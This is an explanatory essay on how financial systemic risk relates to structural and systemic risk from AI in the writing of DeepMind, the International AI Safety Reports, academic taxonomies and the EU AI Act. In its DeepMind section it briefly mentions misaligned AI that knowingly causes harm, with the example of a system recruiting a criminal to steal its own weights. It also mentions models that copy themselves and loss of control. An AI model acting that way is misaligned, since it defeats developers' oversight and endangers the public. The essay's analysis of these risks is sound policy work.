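# Systemic Risk in Finance and Structural Risk from AI: How the Two Concepts Relate and How to Act on Them

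## What systemic risk and structural risk mean

Systemic risk in finance is the risk that a whole financial system stops working and seriously damages the wider economy. This can happen when many banks fail or stop lending at about the same time, so that firms cannot pay wages and households cannot reach their savings. A single bank's failure need not be systemic. Its owners lose their money, but another bank takes over the customers and payments continue. Central banks had a written definition of systemic risk by 1990, and European legislators put one into law after the 2008 financial crisis.

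Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) use "structural risk" to mean risk that arises because a technology shapes, or is shaped by, the incentives and environment in which people act. It can arise without misuse or malfunction. For example, a new weapon may work as designed and belong to a government that wants peace, yet still make war more likely because it leaves rival governments less time to think. Changing any one government's behaviour would then barely lower the risk.

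### How trouble spreads among banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw any day and lends most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 million euros, keeps 10 million in cash and has lent 90 million as mortgages. A rumour then starts a bank run, in which customers ask for 30 million in a single week. The bank must sell mortgages quickly at whatever price buyers offer, and the losses can ruin it even if every borrower would have repaid. Each depositor has good reason to join the run, since those at the front of the queue get all their money and those at the back may get only part.

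Contagion is the spread of failure from one firm to others through the links between them. *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) traces the simplest case. Bank A defaults on a loan from Bank B. If the loss is larger than B's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first), B fails as well and defaults on what it owes to Bank C, and so on. The chain ends at the first bank whose capital exceeds its loss. Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, compared firms with such debts to roped mountaineers, who pull one another off the rock face when one falls.

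Banks that have no dealings with each other can still fail together. If twenty banks along one coast have all lent heavily to fish farms and a disease kills the fish, all twenty take losses in the same month. These banks have a shared exposure, which means that many firms depend on the same asset, supplier or model. *A framework for advice on the systemic risk buffer* (2026), from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, counts reliance on the same source of funding as a similar weakness. It also treats holdings of the same securities as an indirect link between banks, because one bank's hurried sales lower the value of the others' holdings.

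A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in mid-1984, with assets of more than $32 billion. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures bank deposits, protected all of Continental's creditors in full, so no other bank lost anything.

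Rescues of this kind create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Lenders who expect the government to save a large bank have little reason to ask what it does with their money. The bank can then borrow at lower rates than a smaller rival and make loans that the rival would turn down.

### Definitions from 1990 to 2010

The Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), better known as the Lamfalussy Report after the committee's chairman, gave one of the early official definitions of systemic risk. It defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution runs short of cash or fails, cannot pay its debts on time, and so causes others to run short or fail. The central bankers on the committee were studying netting, in which banks offset what they owe one another and pay only the difference.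 If one bank owes another 100 million dollars and is owed 90 million in return, a single payment of 10 million settles both debts.

Netting could raise or lower that risk. It cut payments between banks, by 80% or more in some cases, and where the courts would uphold it, it also reduced what banks stood to lose if one of them failed. It lowered "Herstatt risk" too, the danger that a bank pays out one currency and its partner collapses before delivering the other, as happened with the German bank Herstatt in 1974. But a netting system with many members concentrates risk in the central body that stands between the two sides of every trade, and rules for sharing losses can expose a bank to the failure of a member with which it never traded. The committee also worried about moral hazard, because members of a large system might presume that central banks would never let it collapse, and so build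 it with weak safeguards.

Thirteen years later Kaufman and Scott, an economist and a law professor, still found the term ambiguous. They defined it generally as the probability that an entire system breaks down, as shown by most of its parts moving together. They also found three narrower uses. Some writers meant a big shock that hits most of an economy almost at once, and didn't specify how the shock harms particular banks. Others, including the US Federal Reserve, meant a chain reaction like the one from Bank A to Bank C, in which only the first bank needs to have suffered the original shock. Still others meant a common shock, in which one bank fails and investors withdraw their money from banks with similar loans before working out which are sound. These banks need not owe each other anything. Until investors know which are sound, solvent banks lose funding along with insolvent ones,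 and forced sales push prices below where they later settle.

Kaufman and Scott doubted that the chain reaction was much of a danger. Congressional committee staff had estimated how Continental Illinois's failure would have affected other banks without the rescue. They found that 27 banks would have lost more than their capital if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and that none would have if creditors had lost ten cents. A simulation of losses spreading through US interbank loans in early 1998 also produced few failures. Kaufman and Scott read the American record as showing that trouble at one bank spread almost only to banks with similar loans, and seldom caused a solvent bank to fail. Kaufman (1999) had been blunter in *The Myth of Systemic Risk*, calling the phrase "a scare term" that regulators used to justify their own actions.

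Those figures describe banks in 1984 and 1998. In the years before 2008, wholesale funding (money borrowed from other financial firms and markets) became a significant part of how banks financed their lending. Authorities underestimated the danger, according to the *Flagship Report on Macro-prudential Policy in the Banking Sector* (2014) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU founded after the crisis. The reassuring earlier figures are therefore weak evidence about banks funded in this way. The finding that trouble spreads mainly between banks with similar exposures does not depend on the doubts about chain reactions, and regulators now watch for both similar exposures and chain reactions.

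The law that founded the ESRB, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), defines systemic risk by its consequences. It is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, that is, production and jobs as opposed to finance. The definition contains no chain, run or common shock, so any of them qualifies if the harm could be great enough. Legislators added that every type of financial firm, market and infrastructure may matter to the system to some degree. They reworded the definition in 2019, and under the European Union's current text the economic damage may fall on a single member state, although the risk must still threaten the functioning of the internal market. (The EU's AI Act uses the same two words for something else, a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models.)

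Such a broad definition lets a regulator act on a danger that nobody has seen before, but it gives much less help in deciding over a weekend whether to rescue a particular firm. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010), the economist John Taylor argued that anyone who wants fewer bailouts needs a clear operational definition of systemic risk and a way to measure it. A government would then have no grounds for rescuing a firm whose failure would not pose a systemic risk by that standard.

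### From single banks to the whole system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly looked at banks one at a time. The international capital rules of 1988, for example, set a minimum for each bank separately. Central banks did publish reports on dangers to the whole system, but some authorities had no tools for acting on what they found, and others trusted that the rules for individual firms were enough. They often assumed that publishing a warning would reduce the danger. The ESRB concluded that this approach failed. The crisis cost the median advanced economy output worth 33% of GDP, measured against the earlier trend, and added 21% of GDP to its public debt. The direct cost to the budget was only 3.8% of GDP.

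A financial system can be unsafe even if each bank in it is safe, because an action that protects one bank can hurt the rest. A bank that sells risky assets when prices fall makes itself safer, but if every bank sells at once, prices fall further and all of them lose more. A supervisor who examined each bank alone would have approved of every sale. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system safe, not only each firm in it.

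In February 2009 a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended an EU body to watch over the financial system as a whole. A regulation of November 2010 created that body, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). It can issue warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. De Larosière's group had insisted that watching the system is pointless unless it changes how supervisors treat single firms, and in January 2014 new EU banking rules gave national authorities instruments to make such changes. The ESRB set four aims for using these instruments in banking: to restrain credit growth and debt, to keep banks from funding long loans with money that lenders can withdraw at short notice, to limit concentrated exposures, and to reduce moral hazard. It also warned of a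 bias towards inaction, because people see the costs of such rules at once but do not see the crises they prevent.

Macroprudential regulators use "structural" in their own way, for the kind of systemic risk that comes from how the financial system is built. They contrast it with cyclical risk, which rises and falls with credit and asset prices. The ESRB's handbook for national authorities (2018) describes structural risk as "long-term, non-cyclical". Norway has a separate capital requirement for each kind. Its countercyclical buffer, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (loans and securities, with riskier ones counted more heavily), is meant for periods of rapid growth in credit and asset prices. Its systemic risk buffer, 4.5%, is meant for features such as high debt and close links between banks, which change little from year to year.

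Norges Bank acknowledges that cyclical and structural risks are hard to separate, and that weaknesses in one can worsen weaknesses in the other. Hodula, Janku and Pfeifer, in *Interaction of Cyclical and Structural Systemic Risks*, found some support for the second point in data from 30 countries between 2006 and 2019, where high structural risk may help explain why some downturns were more severe than others. The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lists contagion and concentration among the structural risks. In banking, then, "structural" describes how the system is laid out, including the channels through which losses spread, whereas writers on AI use it mainly for the pressures on people within a system.

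### Structural risk in writing on AI

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting dangers from AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person does harm with a system, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on remedies for that step, such as keeping the tool from the wrong person or making engineers more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the causes often lay much further back.

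Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their example from 1914, when European armies depended on railways to move their troops. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped push governments acting out of fear and uncertainty into a very large war. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is better used to illustrate the mechanism than to prove it.

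They separate the structural view from the misuse and accident views by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. If stopping one criminal or retraining one engineer would greatly reduce the chance of harm, then misuse or accident describes the problem well enough. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this with an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

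AI can make war more likely by changing the pressures on governments. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and AI that analyses data from many sensors might let a state find missiles and submarines that were once hidden. A government that feared for its weapons would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The war that followed might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see similar effects outside the military, such as when AI favours big companies over small ones or makes personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

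Existing structures also affect the safety of AI systems. In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

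The Uber case is a rather poor fit for the test of changing one agent's behaviour, because a single decision to leave the brake on could have prevented this death. That decision would not have eased the pressure on the next team. The structural claim is easier to defend about how often people make choices like turning the brake off than about any one crash. It also leads to different remedies. Within a country, legislators and courts can change the pressures on every company at once. No authority can do that between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the US defence official Bob Work, who thought that his country would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. Their article offers no way to measure how strong such pressures have become and gives no figures for any of the risks it describes.

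### Why people keep choosing risk

Both subjects use some terms from research on complex systems. Feedback occurs when an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Tight coupling means that parts depend on one another so closely that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in, as with the railway timetables of 1914. Emergence is behaviour that a system shows as a whole but none of its parts shows alone, such as a traffic jam. A cascade is a series of failures in which each one causes the next.

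Systemic risk in finance is about how damage spreads through a system, so the concept directs attention to debts, common holdings and the point at which losses stop. Structural risk is about why competent and well-meaning people keep choosing risk. Economists have worked on that question too. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks that reach a system from outside, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. They argue that endogenous risk does the greatest damage in financial markets.

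When the Millennium Bridge in London opened in June 2000, thousands of people walked onto it and it swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. It then closed for more than 18 months. A walking person pushes slightly to the left and right about once a second, and in a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. But once the bridge moved a little, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moved the bridge further and made everyone shift again. This made it nearly certain that a thousand people would fall into step, which would almost never happen if they were walking independently. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more were added.

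Markets meet the same conditions, since traders react to prices and their trades move prices. Danielsson and Shin complain that risk managers treat the market as roulette, where bets don't affect the ball, when in a crisis it is closer to poker. Their first case is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds at the time used portfolio insurance, which imitates a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If Π is the price of the option and p is the price of the share, the option's delta, Δ = dΠ/dp, is negative, because the right to sell gains value as the share loses it. A fund can copy the option by selling |Δ| borrowed shares and holding Π − pΔ in cash. If the share price moves a little, to p′, this portfolio is worth Π + Δ(p′ − p), close to the option's new price. As the share price falls, Δ moves towards −1, so the fund has to sell more shares after every fall.

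One small fund can do this without consequence. In 1987, funds with about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value, followed formal programmes of this kind. Prices fell by around 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. The models called for sales of about $12 billion, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, and the rest was still to be sold when the market opened on Monday the 19th, the day of the crash. The method depended on always finding buyers, and it stopped working once so many funds relied on it.

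Their account of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that ran into crisis in 1998, comes closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, because it covers the years in which the conditions for the crisis built up. LTCM bought riskier assets and bet against safer ones that usually moved with them, keeping the difference in return. Its profits drew imitators, including the trading desks of large investment banks. As they crowded in, the profit on each trade shrank, and calm markets encouraged them to borrow more. Each of these decisions made sense for the firm that made it. In July 1998 Salomon Brothers closed one such desk. As firms left these trades, their sales moved prices against everyone still holding them. Lenders then demanded more cash from the firms that were losing money, which had to sell as well.

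A blog post from the LSE applies the same reasoning to the years before 2008, when markets looked so calm that people spoke of a "Great Moderation". Because the system seemed safe, its members took on more risk until it became fragile. Danielsson and Shin chose episodes that suit their argument, and three episodes cannot show that endogenous risk does the most harm in general. But unlike Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they give conditions under which it should matter. When traders hold varied opinions and positions, it is reasonable to treat risk as coming from outside. Endogenous risk becomes more dangerous when most traders expect prices to move the same way and trade accordingly.

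British regulators faced a case of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. The test is prudent for a single insurer, but when every insurer has to pass it while prices are already falling, they may all need to sell shares at once, which deepens the fall. Asking one insurer to keep its shares would have changed little, and the authorities suspended the test for the whole industry for several weeks.

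## Finding out which meaning a document on AI uses

The words "systemic" and "structural" have no settled meanings in writing on AI. Google DeepMind uses "structural" for dangers that arise among many actors. The International AI Safety Reports use "systemic" for nearly the same thing. In EU law, "systemic" refers to dangers from the most capable models. A reader who applies one text's meaning to another will misread the second text.

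The safest way to find out is to look up the document's definition, often in a glossary or in the first articles of a law, and check whether it names a system that could stop working. Financial definitions name one, but most definitions in writing on AI describe where a harm comes from or how large it is. Defining risks by their source produces a different list than defining them by their size.

Suppose forty lenders use the same general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) to judge loan applications. The model is three years old, cheap and no longer among the best. It underestimates how often people with seasonal jobs fail to repay. After a poor summer, all forty lenders take losses in the same months and stop lending. A bank supervisor would call this a shared exposure and, if it damaged the economy seriously enough, a systemic risk.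 Texts on AI differ on whether it would count as a systemic risk.

### Google DeepMind's "structural risks"

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the dangers into four areas. In misuse, a user tells the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing, for instance by overloading a power line that needed maintenance. Structural risks are harms from "multi-agent dynamics" among people, organisations or AI systems, "which would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour" or one system's alignment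 or safety controls.

This is the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019, except that the actors now include AI systems. Allan Dafoe is an author of both papers. Only some financial contagion passes the test. In the chain from Bank A to Bank C, saving Bank A would have prevented every later failure, so the harm is not structural in this sense. When many banks sell mortgages in a falling market, one bank keeping its mortgages would change little, so that harm is structural.

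The case of the forty lenders is mixed. Correcting the one model would have prevented the losses, so the error is a mistake in DeepMind's terms. But the competition that led the lenders to pick the same cheap product is structural.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the plan because, they explain, the category is much bigger than the others and each risk in it often needs its own approach. An AI developer is also badly placed to deal with these risks, which often call for "new norms or institutions". They also leave out mistakes, in this case because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. A reader can therefore infer little from "out of scope" about how serious Shah and colleagues think structural risks are. They do warn that competition could cause a "race to the bottom on safety", which is a structural risk by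 their own definition.

They add that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Some of the technical work may also help with structural risks. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments can require targets that are hard to state as exact rules.

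### "Systemic" in the International AI Safety Reports

The governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, written with 96 experts, is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond roughly to misuse and accidents, the categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. The report calls the third category "systemic", where Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "structural".

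The 2025 edition has six systemic topics: the labour market, the gap between countries in AI research, "market concentration and single points of failure", the environment, privacy and copyright. The third is close to the financial idea of shared exposure, because a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. The forty lenders belong under this topic. Copyright doesn't fit the financial or the structural idea very well, since one company can infringe a copyright with a single act. The heading seems to be used for large concerns that don't involve malicious use or malfunction.

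The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines "systemic risks" in its glossary as risks that arise from how AI "changes human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures, rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is close to structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it, but it does not include a test of what one actor could have changed. According to a note in the same entry, the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. The two meanings are almost opposites, because the glossary excludes risks that come directly from capabilities and the Act covers only risks specific to capabilities.

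The latest edition, from 2026, keeps only two systemic topics, labour markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. That focus fits poorly with a category for risks that do not come directly from capabilities. It also left the report without a chapter on single points of failure, the danger that most resembles a banking crisis.

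The chapter on labour markets describes many employers who each decide how much work to give to AI. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while other studies found falling demand for younger workers in exposed occupations. The chapter on autonomy covers people who rely on AI and lose skills or judgement. In one clinical study, after some months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. Neither chapter is about a system that stops working. Bengio and colleagues mention that losses of autonomy might build up across linked economic and political systems until they cross a threshold, but they call this highly speculative.

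### "Systemic" in the academic literature

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed how academics describe systemic risks from AI. They searched three academic databases for terms including "systemic risk" and "structural risk", along with "catastrophic", "existential" and "societal" risk. They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. After three researchers independently screened these by title and abstract, the team kept 112 for a closer check and included 86 in the review.

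The team used these to draw up 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The search pooled all the terms, so the result cannot show which word academics prefer for which idea. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledged that they based this first version on a rapid review, included many documents that had not been peer reviewed, and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

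They say they use the term differently from finance, where it "typically describes the potential collapse of an entire financial system". They adopted the AI Act's definition, expecting it to set a precedent for other countries. In practice they took from it the idea of large-scale harm to society and searched the literature on AI in general, so their categories are not limited to the most advanced models.

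A second list, of 50 sources of risk, includes the financial mechanisms: monoculture (the use of the same or closely similar models by many decision-makers), dependence on a few providers, and links between AI networks through which problems can cascade. Uuk and colleagues would therefore class the forty lenders as an economic risk whose source is monoculture. A bank run can ruin a bank in days, but Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden event.

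Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use "systemic" for a largely structural argument. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* is subtitled "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, firms and governments have less reason to serve the public, and people may permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever seizes power. A firm that kept its human staff would fall behind its competitors, so its restraint would barely lower the risk. Their argument is closer to the financial meaning of "systemic" when they say that losing influence over the economy makes it harder for people to keep influence over politics and culture.

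### The AI Act's definition

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, and required openness about some others. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, since the same model can write a poem or assess a loan. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, during the negotiations, and whether to regulate the models themselves became one of the most contested questions. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the political deal of 8 December 2023. The deal added systemic risk as a new category, with extra duties for companies that provide models in that category, and drew partly on the Digital Services Act, an EU law about online platforms.

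The definition is in Article 3(65), and a risk has to meet every part of it.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) explains that high-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. (The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.) Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, show that "specific" allows three readings:

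- The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Very little would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk is markedly higher in the most advanced models.
- The risk comes from something that advanced models can do, even if weaker ones can do it too. False statements and discrimination would then qualify, because any model that writes text can produce them.

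Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be as open as the last reading, but they conclude that the law refers to a markedly higher level of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and its introduction describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Suppose one kind of misuse would cause expected damage of 1 million euros a year with an old model and 50 million with a new one. That risk is specific to the new model's capabilities. Another danger with expected damage of 200 million a year under either model is not specific, although it does more damage.

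The forty lenders' losses do not meet this condition, because they come from an old model that is no better than many others. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so other duties apply, but these are mainly meant to protect the applicants.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society in general. The regulation that founded the European Systemic Risk Board also mentions the internal market, but it requires the harm to begin with a disruption in the financial system, while Article 3(65) doesn't require any system to break down.

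Lawyers can read "market" narrowly, as trade, or broadly, as an order shaped by laws and fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues favour the broad reading but admit that the wording does not settle the question. Some harms would count as harms to the market on either reading. For example, a biased model that keeps employers from hiring the best candidates violates those candidates' rights and damages the labour market.

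Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products that companies build on it, and on to their customers. Despite the word "propagated", this is usually closer to a shared exposure than to contagion, because a flaw in the model is already present in the products built on it, and one product can fail without harming the next.

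Contagion appears in Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law without creating duties. It is the last of many examples of risk, which range from major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors to biased content and models that copy themselves. The risk is that an event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This includes a chain reaction confined to one city, which would rarely count as systemic in finance.

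Legislators adopted this wording in 2024, but a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Neither change concerns the meaning of systemic risk. It is still better to quote Article 3(65) from the consolidated text, which includes later amendments.

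### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues recount that the negotiators disagreed about whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or should give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. Harms to fundamental rights were more likely to occur soon, but giving them equal weight would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

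The Code names five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over AI;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Providers must also look for other risks among the five types, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will include discrimination or false statements in practice. The list of characteristics that help to show whether a risk is systemic still contains ideas from finance, such as high velocity, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal.

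DeepMind's scheme instead classifies weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation mostly as misuse, and loss of control mostly as misalignment. So the Code's list of "systemic" risks largely matches what DeepMind's plan covers, and the list mostly omits the "structural" risks that DeepMind leaves out. A company that reported only on the four specified risks could meet that part of the Code without considering how its competition with other companies affects safety.

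### The Digital Services Act's list

The Digital Services Act puts duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It uses "systemic risk" without defining it. Article 34 instead lists what the companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
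- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The companies must also examine how their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, affect these risks. A recital refers to "rapid and wide" dissemination. Problems on platforms spread from user to user, since each person who shares a false story can cause others to share it, and this is closer to contagion than the AI Act's value chain is. The list does not mention financial stability, and lenders are not platforms, so the case of the forty lenders falls outside it.

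Hacker and colleagues think this law handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does. This law has no condition about the market, although both laws rest on the same treaty article, and it doesn't limit the concept to the most advanced platforms. Other scholars they cite object that its open list lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine what the term means.

Some harms arise only when a model and a platform are combined. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that has assessed its platform under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the matching duties for a model built into it, unless significant new risks emerge. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal went further and left advance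 investigations of such combinations to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues accept this arrangement only if companies assess the model and the platform together.

### Criticisms of the legal definitions

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act defines systemic risk by the properties of single models, whereas finance researchers have spent decades studying how the parts of a system interact. They also point out that an older model can lose its systemic status when better models appear, because it is no longer among the most advanced, even if it is as widely used and as dangerous as before. This differs from finance, where a bank that is too big to fail remains so even if a rival grows larger.

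People have used image models that were never near the frontier to make fake nude images of real people, which is evidence that weaker models can do serious harm. The EU has since banned apps that do this, which supports the point and also shows that legislators can act on a serious danger without calling it systemic.

In place of the Act's definition they propose four criteria, taken from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They look at the scale and scope of the damage, at whether there is a collective harm greater than the sum of individual ones, at whether the harm may be irreversible, and at whether complex links allow it to cascade. They also separate four levels at which such risks appear:

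- A single model fails, and so do the many products that rely on it.
- Several models fail in the same way, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data.
- A model and a platform amplify each other's effects, as with Grok on X.
- An institution such as a police force or a bank builds AI into its decisions and entrenches the model's errors.

The forty lenders fit the first level, and they would fit the second if they used different models with the same blind spot. The financial idea of shared exposure applies fully here.

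Hacker and colleagues find that large-scale discrimination, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and environmental damage all count as systemic under their criteria. They think discrimination and environmental damage also qualify under the AI Act, although studies disagree about whether bias grows with a model's size. Hallucinations are harder to fit under the Act. One study found false references in 40% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 29% with its successor GPT-4, so the more advanced model was less risky by this measure. Hallucinations might still qualify if people trust the better model more and act on its errors.

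These tests show what the Act could miss, but they are less useful for finding the limits of the proposed concept. The criteria include no numbers, and all three examples meet them. Environmental damage counts as "interconnected" partly because a hotter planet needs more cooling and therefore more energy. This feedback doesn't resemble a failure that spreads from one AI system to another. A regulator using these criteria would recognise many more risks than under the Act and would still have to decide which to address first.

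Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues instead that legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what nobody yet knew about general-purpose models. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, so a company cannot tell far in advance where the threshold will be, and the threshold does not specify which harm to prevent. The Code of Practice later supplied the details. More than a thousand interested parties helped draft it, including the companies whose models it covers. Carey feared that the companies' expertise would steer the Code towards risks that engineers can measure, and he noted that a draft had moved fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". The final Code also left fundamental rights out of its four specified risks. The omission is consistent with his fear but does not prove that the companies caused it.

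He also finds a gap between models and systems. A model can do nothing until someone builds it into a system, for example by adding a chat window, and the harm happens when people use that system. But the duties about systemic risk fall on the model's provider, while the maker of a system built on it mostly has to disclose its use of AI, unless the use is high-risk.

Economists have long counted shocks from outside the financial system as a source of systemic risk, and some of the writers Kaufman and Scott surveyed used the term to mean exactly that. Carey's contrast between finance and AI therefore needs some correction, because he writes that financial systemic risk comes from failures inside the system, whereas the risks of AI also come from its contact with the society around it. A more important difference is that a bank supervisor knows which system has to keep working, while the AI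 Act does not identify such a system.

The criticism most relevant to bank supervisors predates Article 3(65). Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, studied the law as of February 2023, when the draft Act had "high-risk" uses but no systemic category. They objected that "high risk" covered only harm to individuals, however many, and left out losses that spread from one firm through the financial system and the danger that firms with similar models all take the same loss. The list in the draft Digital Services Act did not cover these dangers either. Keller and colleagues added that uniform rules might themselves lead companies to build similar products with similar weaknesses.

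Legislators later added the term "systemic risk" to the AI Act, but they gave it a meaning that does not address this criticism. The forty lenders could cause the kind of crisis Keller and colleagues had in mind, but the new category does not apply to their model because it is old and ordinary.

### The case for starting from capabilities

There are practical reasons for the Act's approach. A legal duty works only if someone can carry it out. A developer can test before release whether its model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but it cannot test in the same way how forty lenders will behave in a recession. DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its plan. Shah and colleagues also argue that developers cannot wait for severe harms before deciding how to prevent them. The most advanced models are a sensible place to look first for dangers that grow with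 capability.

Hacker and colleagues agree that a cut-off can spare small companies, give everyone a clear line and direct officials to the most likely sources of danger. They propose keeping the cut-off to determine who has duties but removing it from the definition of the risk, so that the law would no longer imply that weaker models cannot pose a systemic risk.

Dropping the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities seems the better way to write the law, but the same companies would then have to assess many more risks, including those whose costs they could not predict during the negotiations over the Code. The change would still not cover the forty lenders, because the provider of their old model would remain below the cut-off. Keller and colleagues hoped that financial regulators would strengthen their own instruments for such cases, and under the Act's present definition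 those regulators are still the ones to ask.

The table lists what each text means and how much of the financial concept it keeps.

| Text | Word used | What it refers to | Financial idea that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Structural | Harm among many actors that changing one person or system would not have prevented | Losses that grow because everyone reacts at once |
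| Bengio (2025 report) | Systemic | Six broad concerns, from jobs to copyright | Shared exposure, under "single points of failure" |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026 report) | Systemic | Changes in behaviour, organisations and society | Very little |
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic | Large-scale harm to society, in 13 categories | Contagion and shared exposure, as sources of risk |
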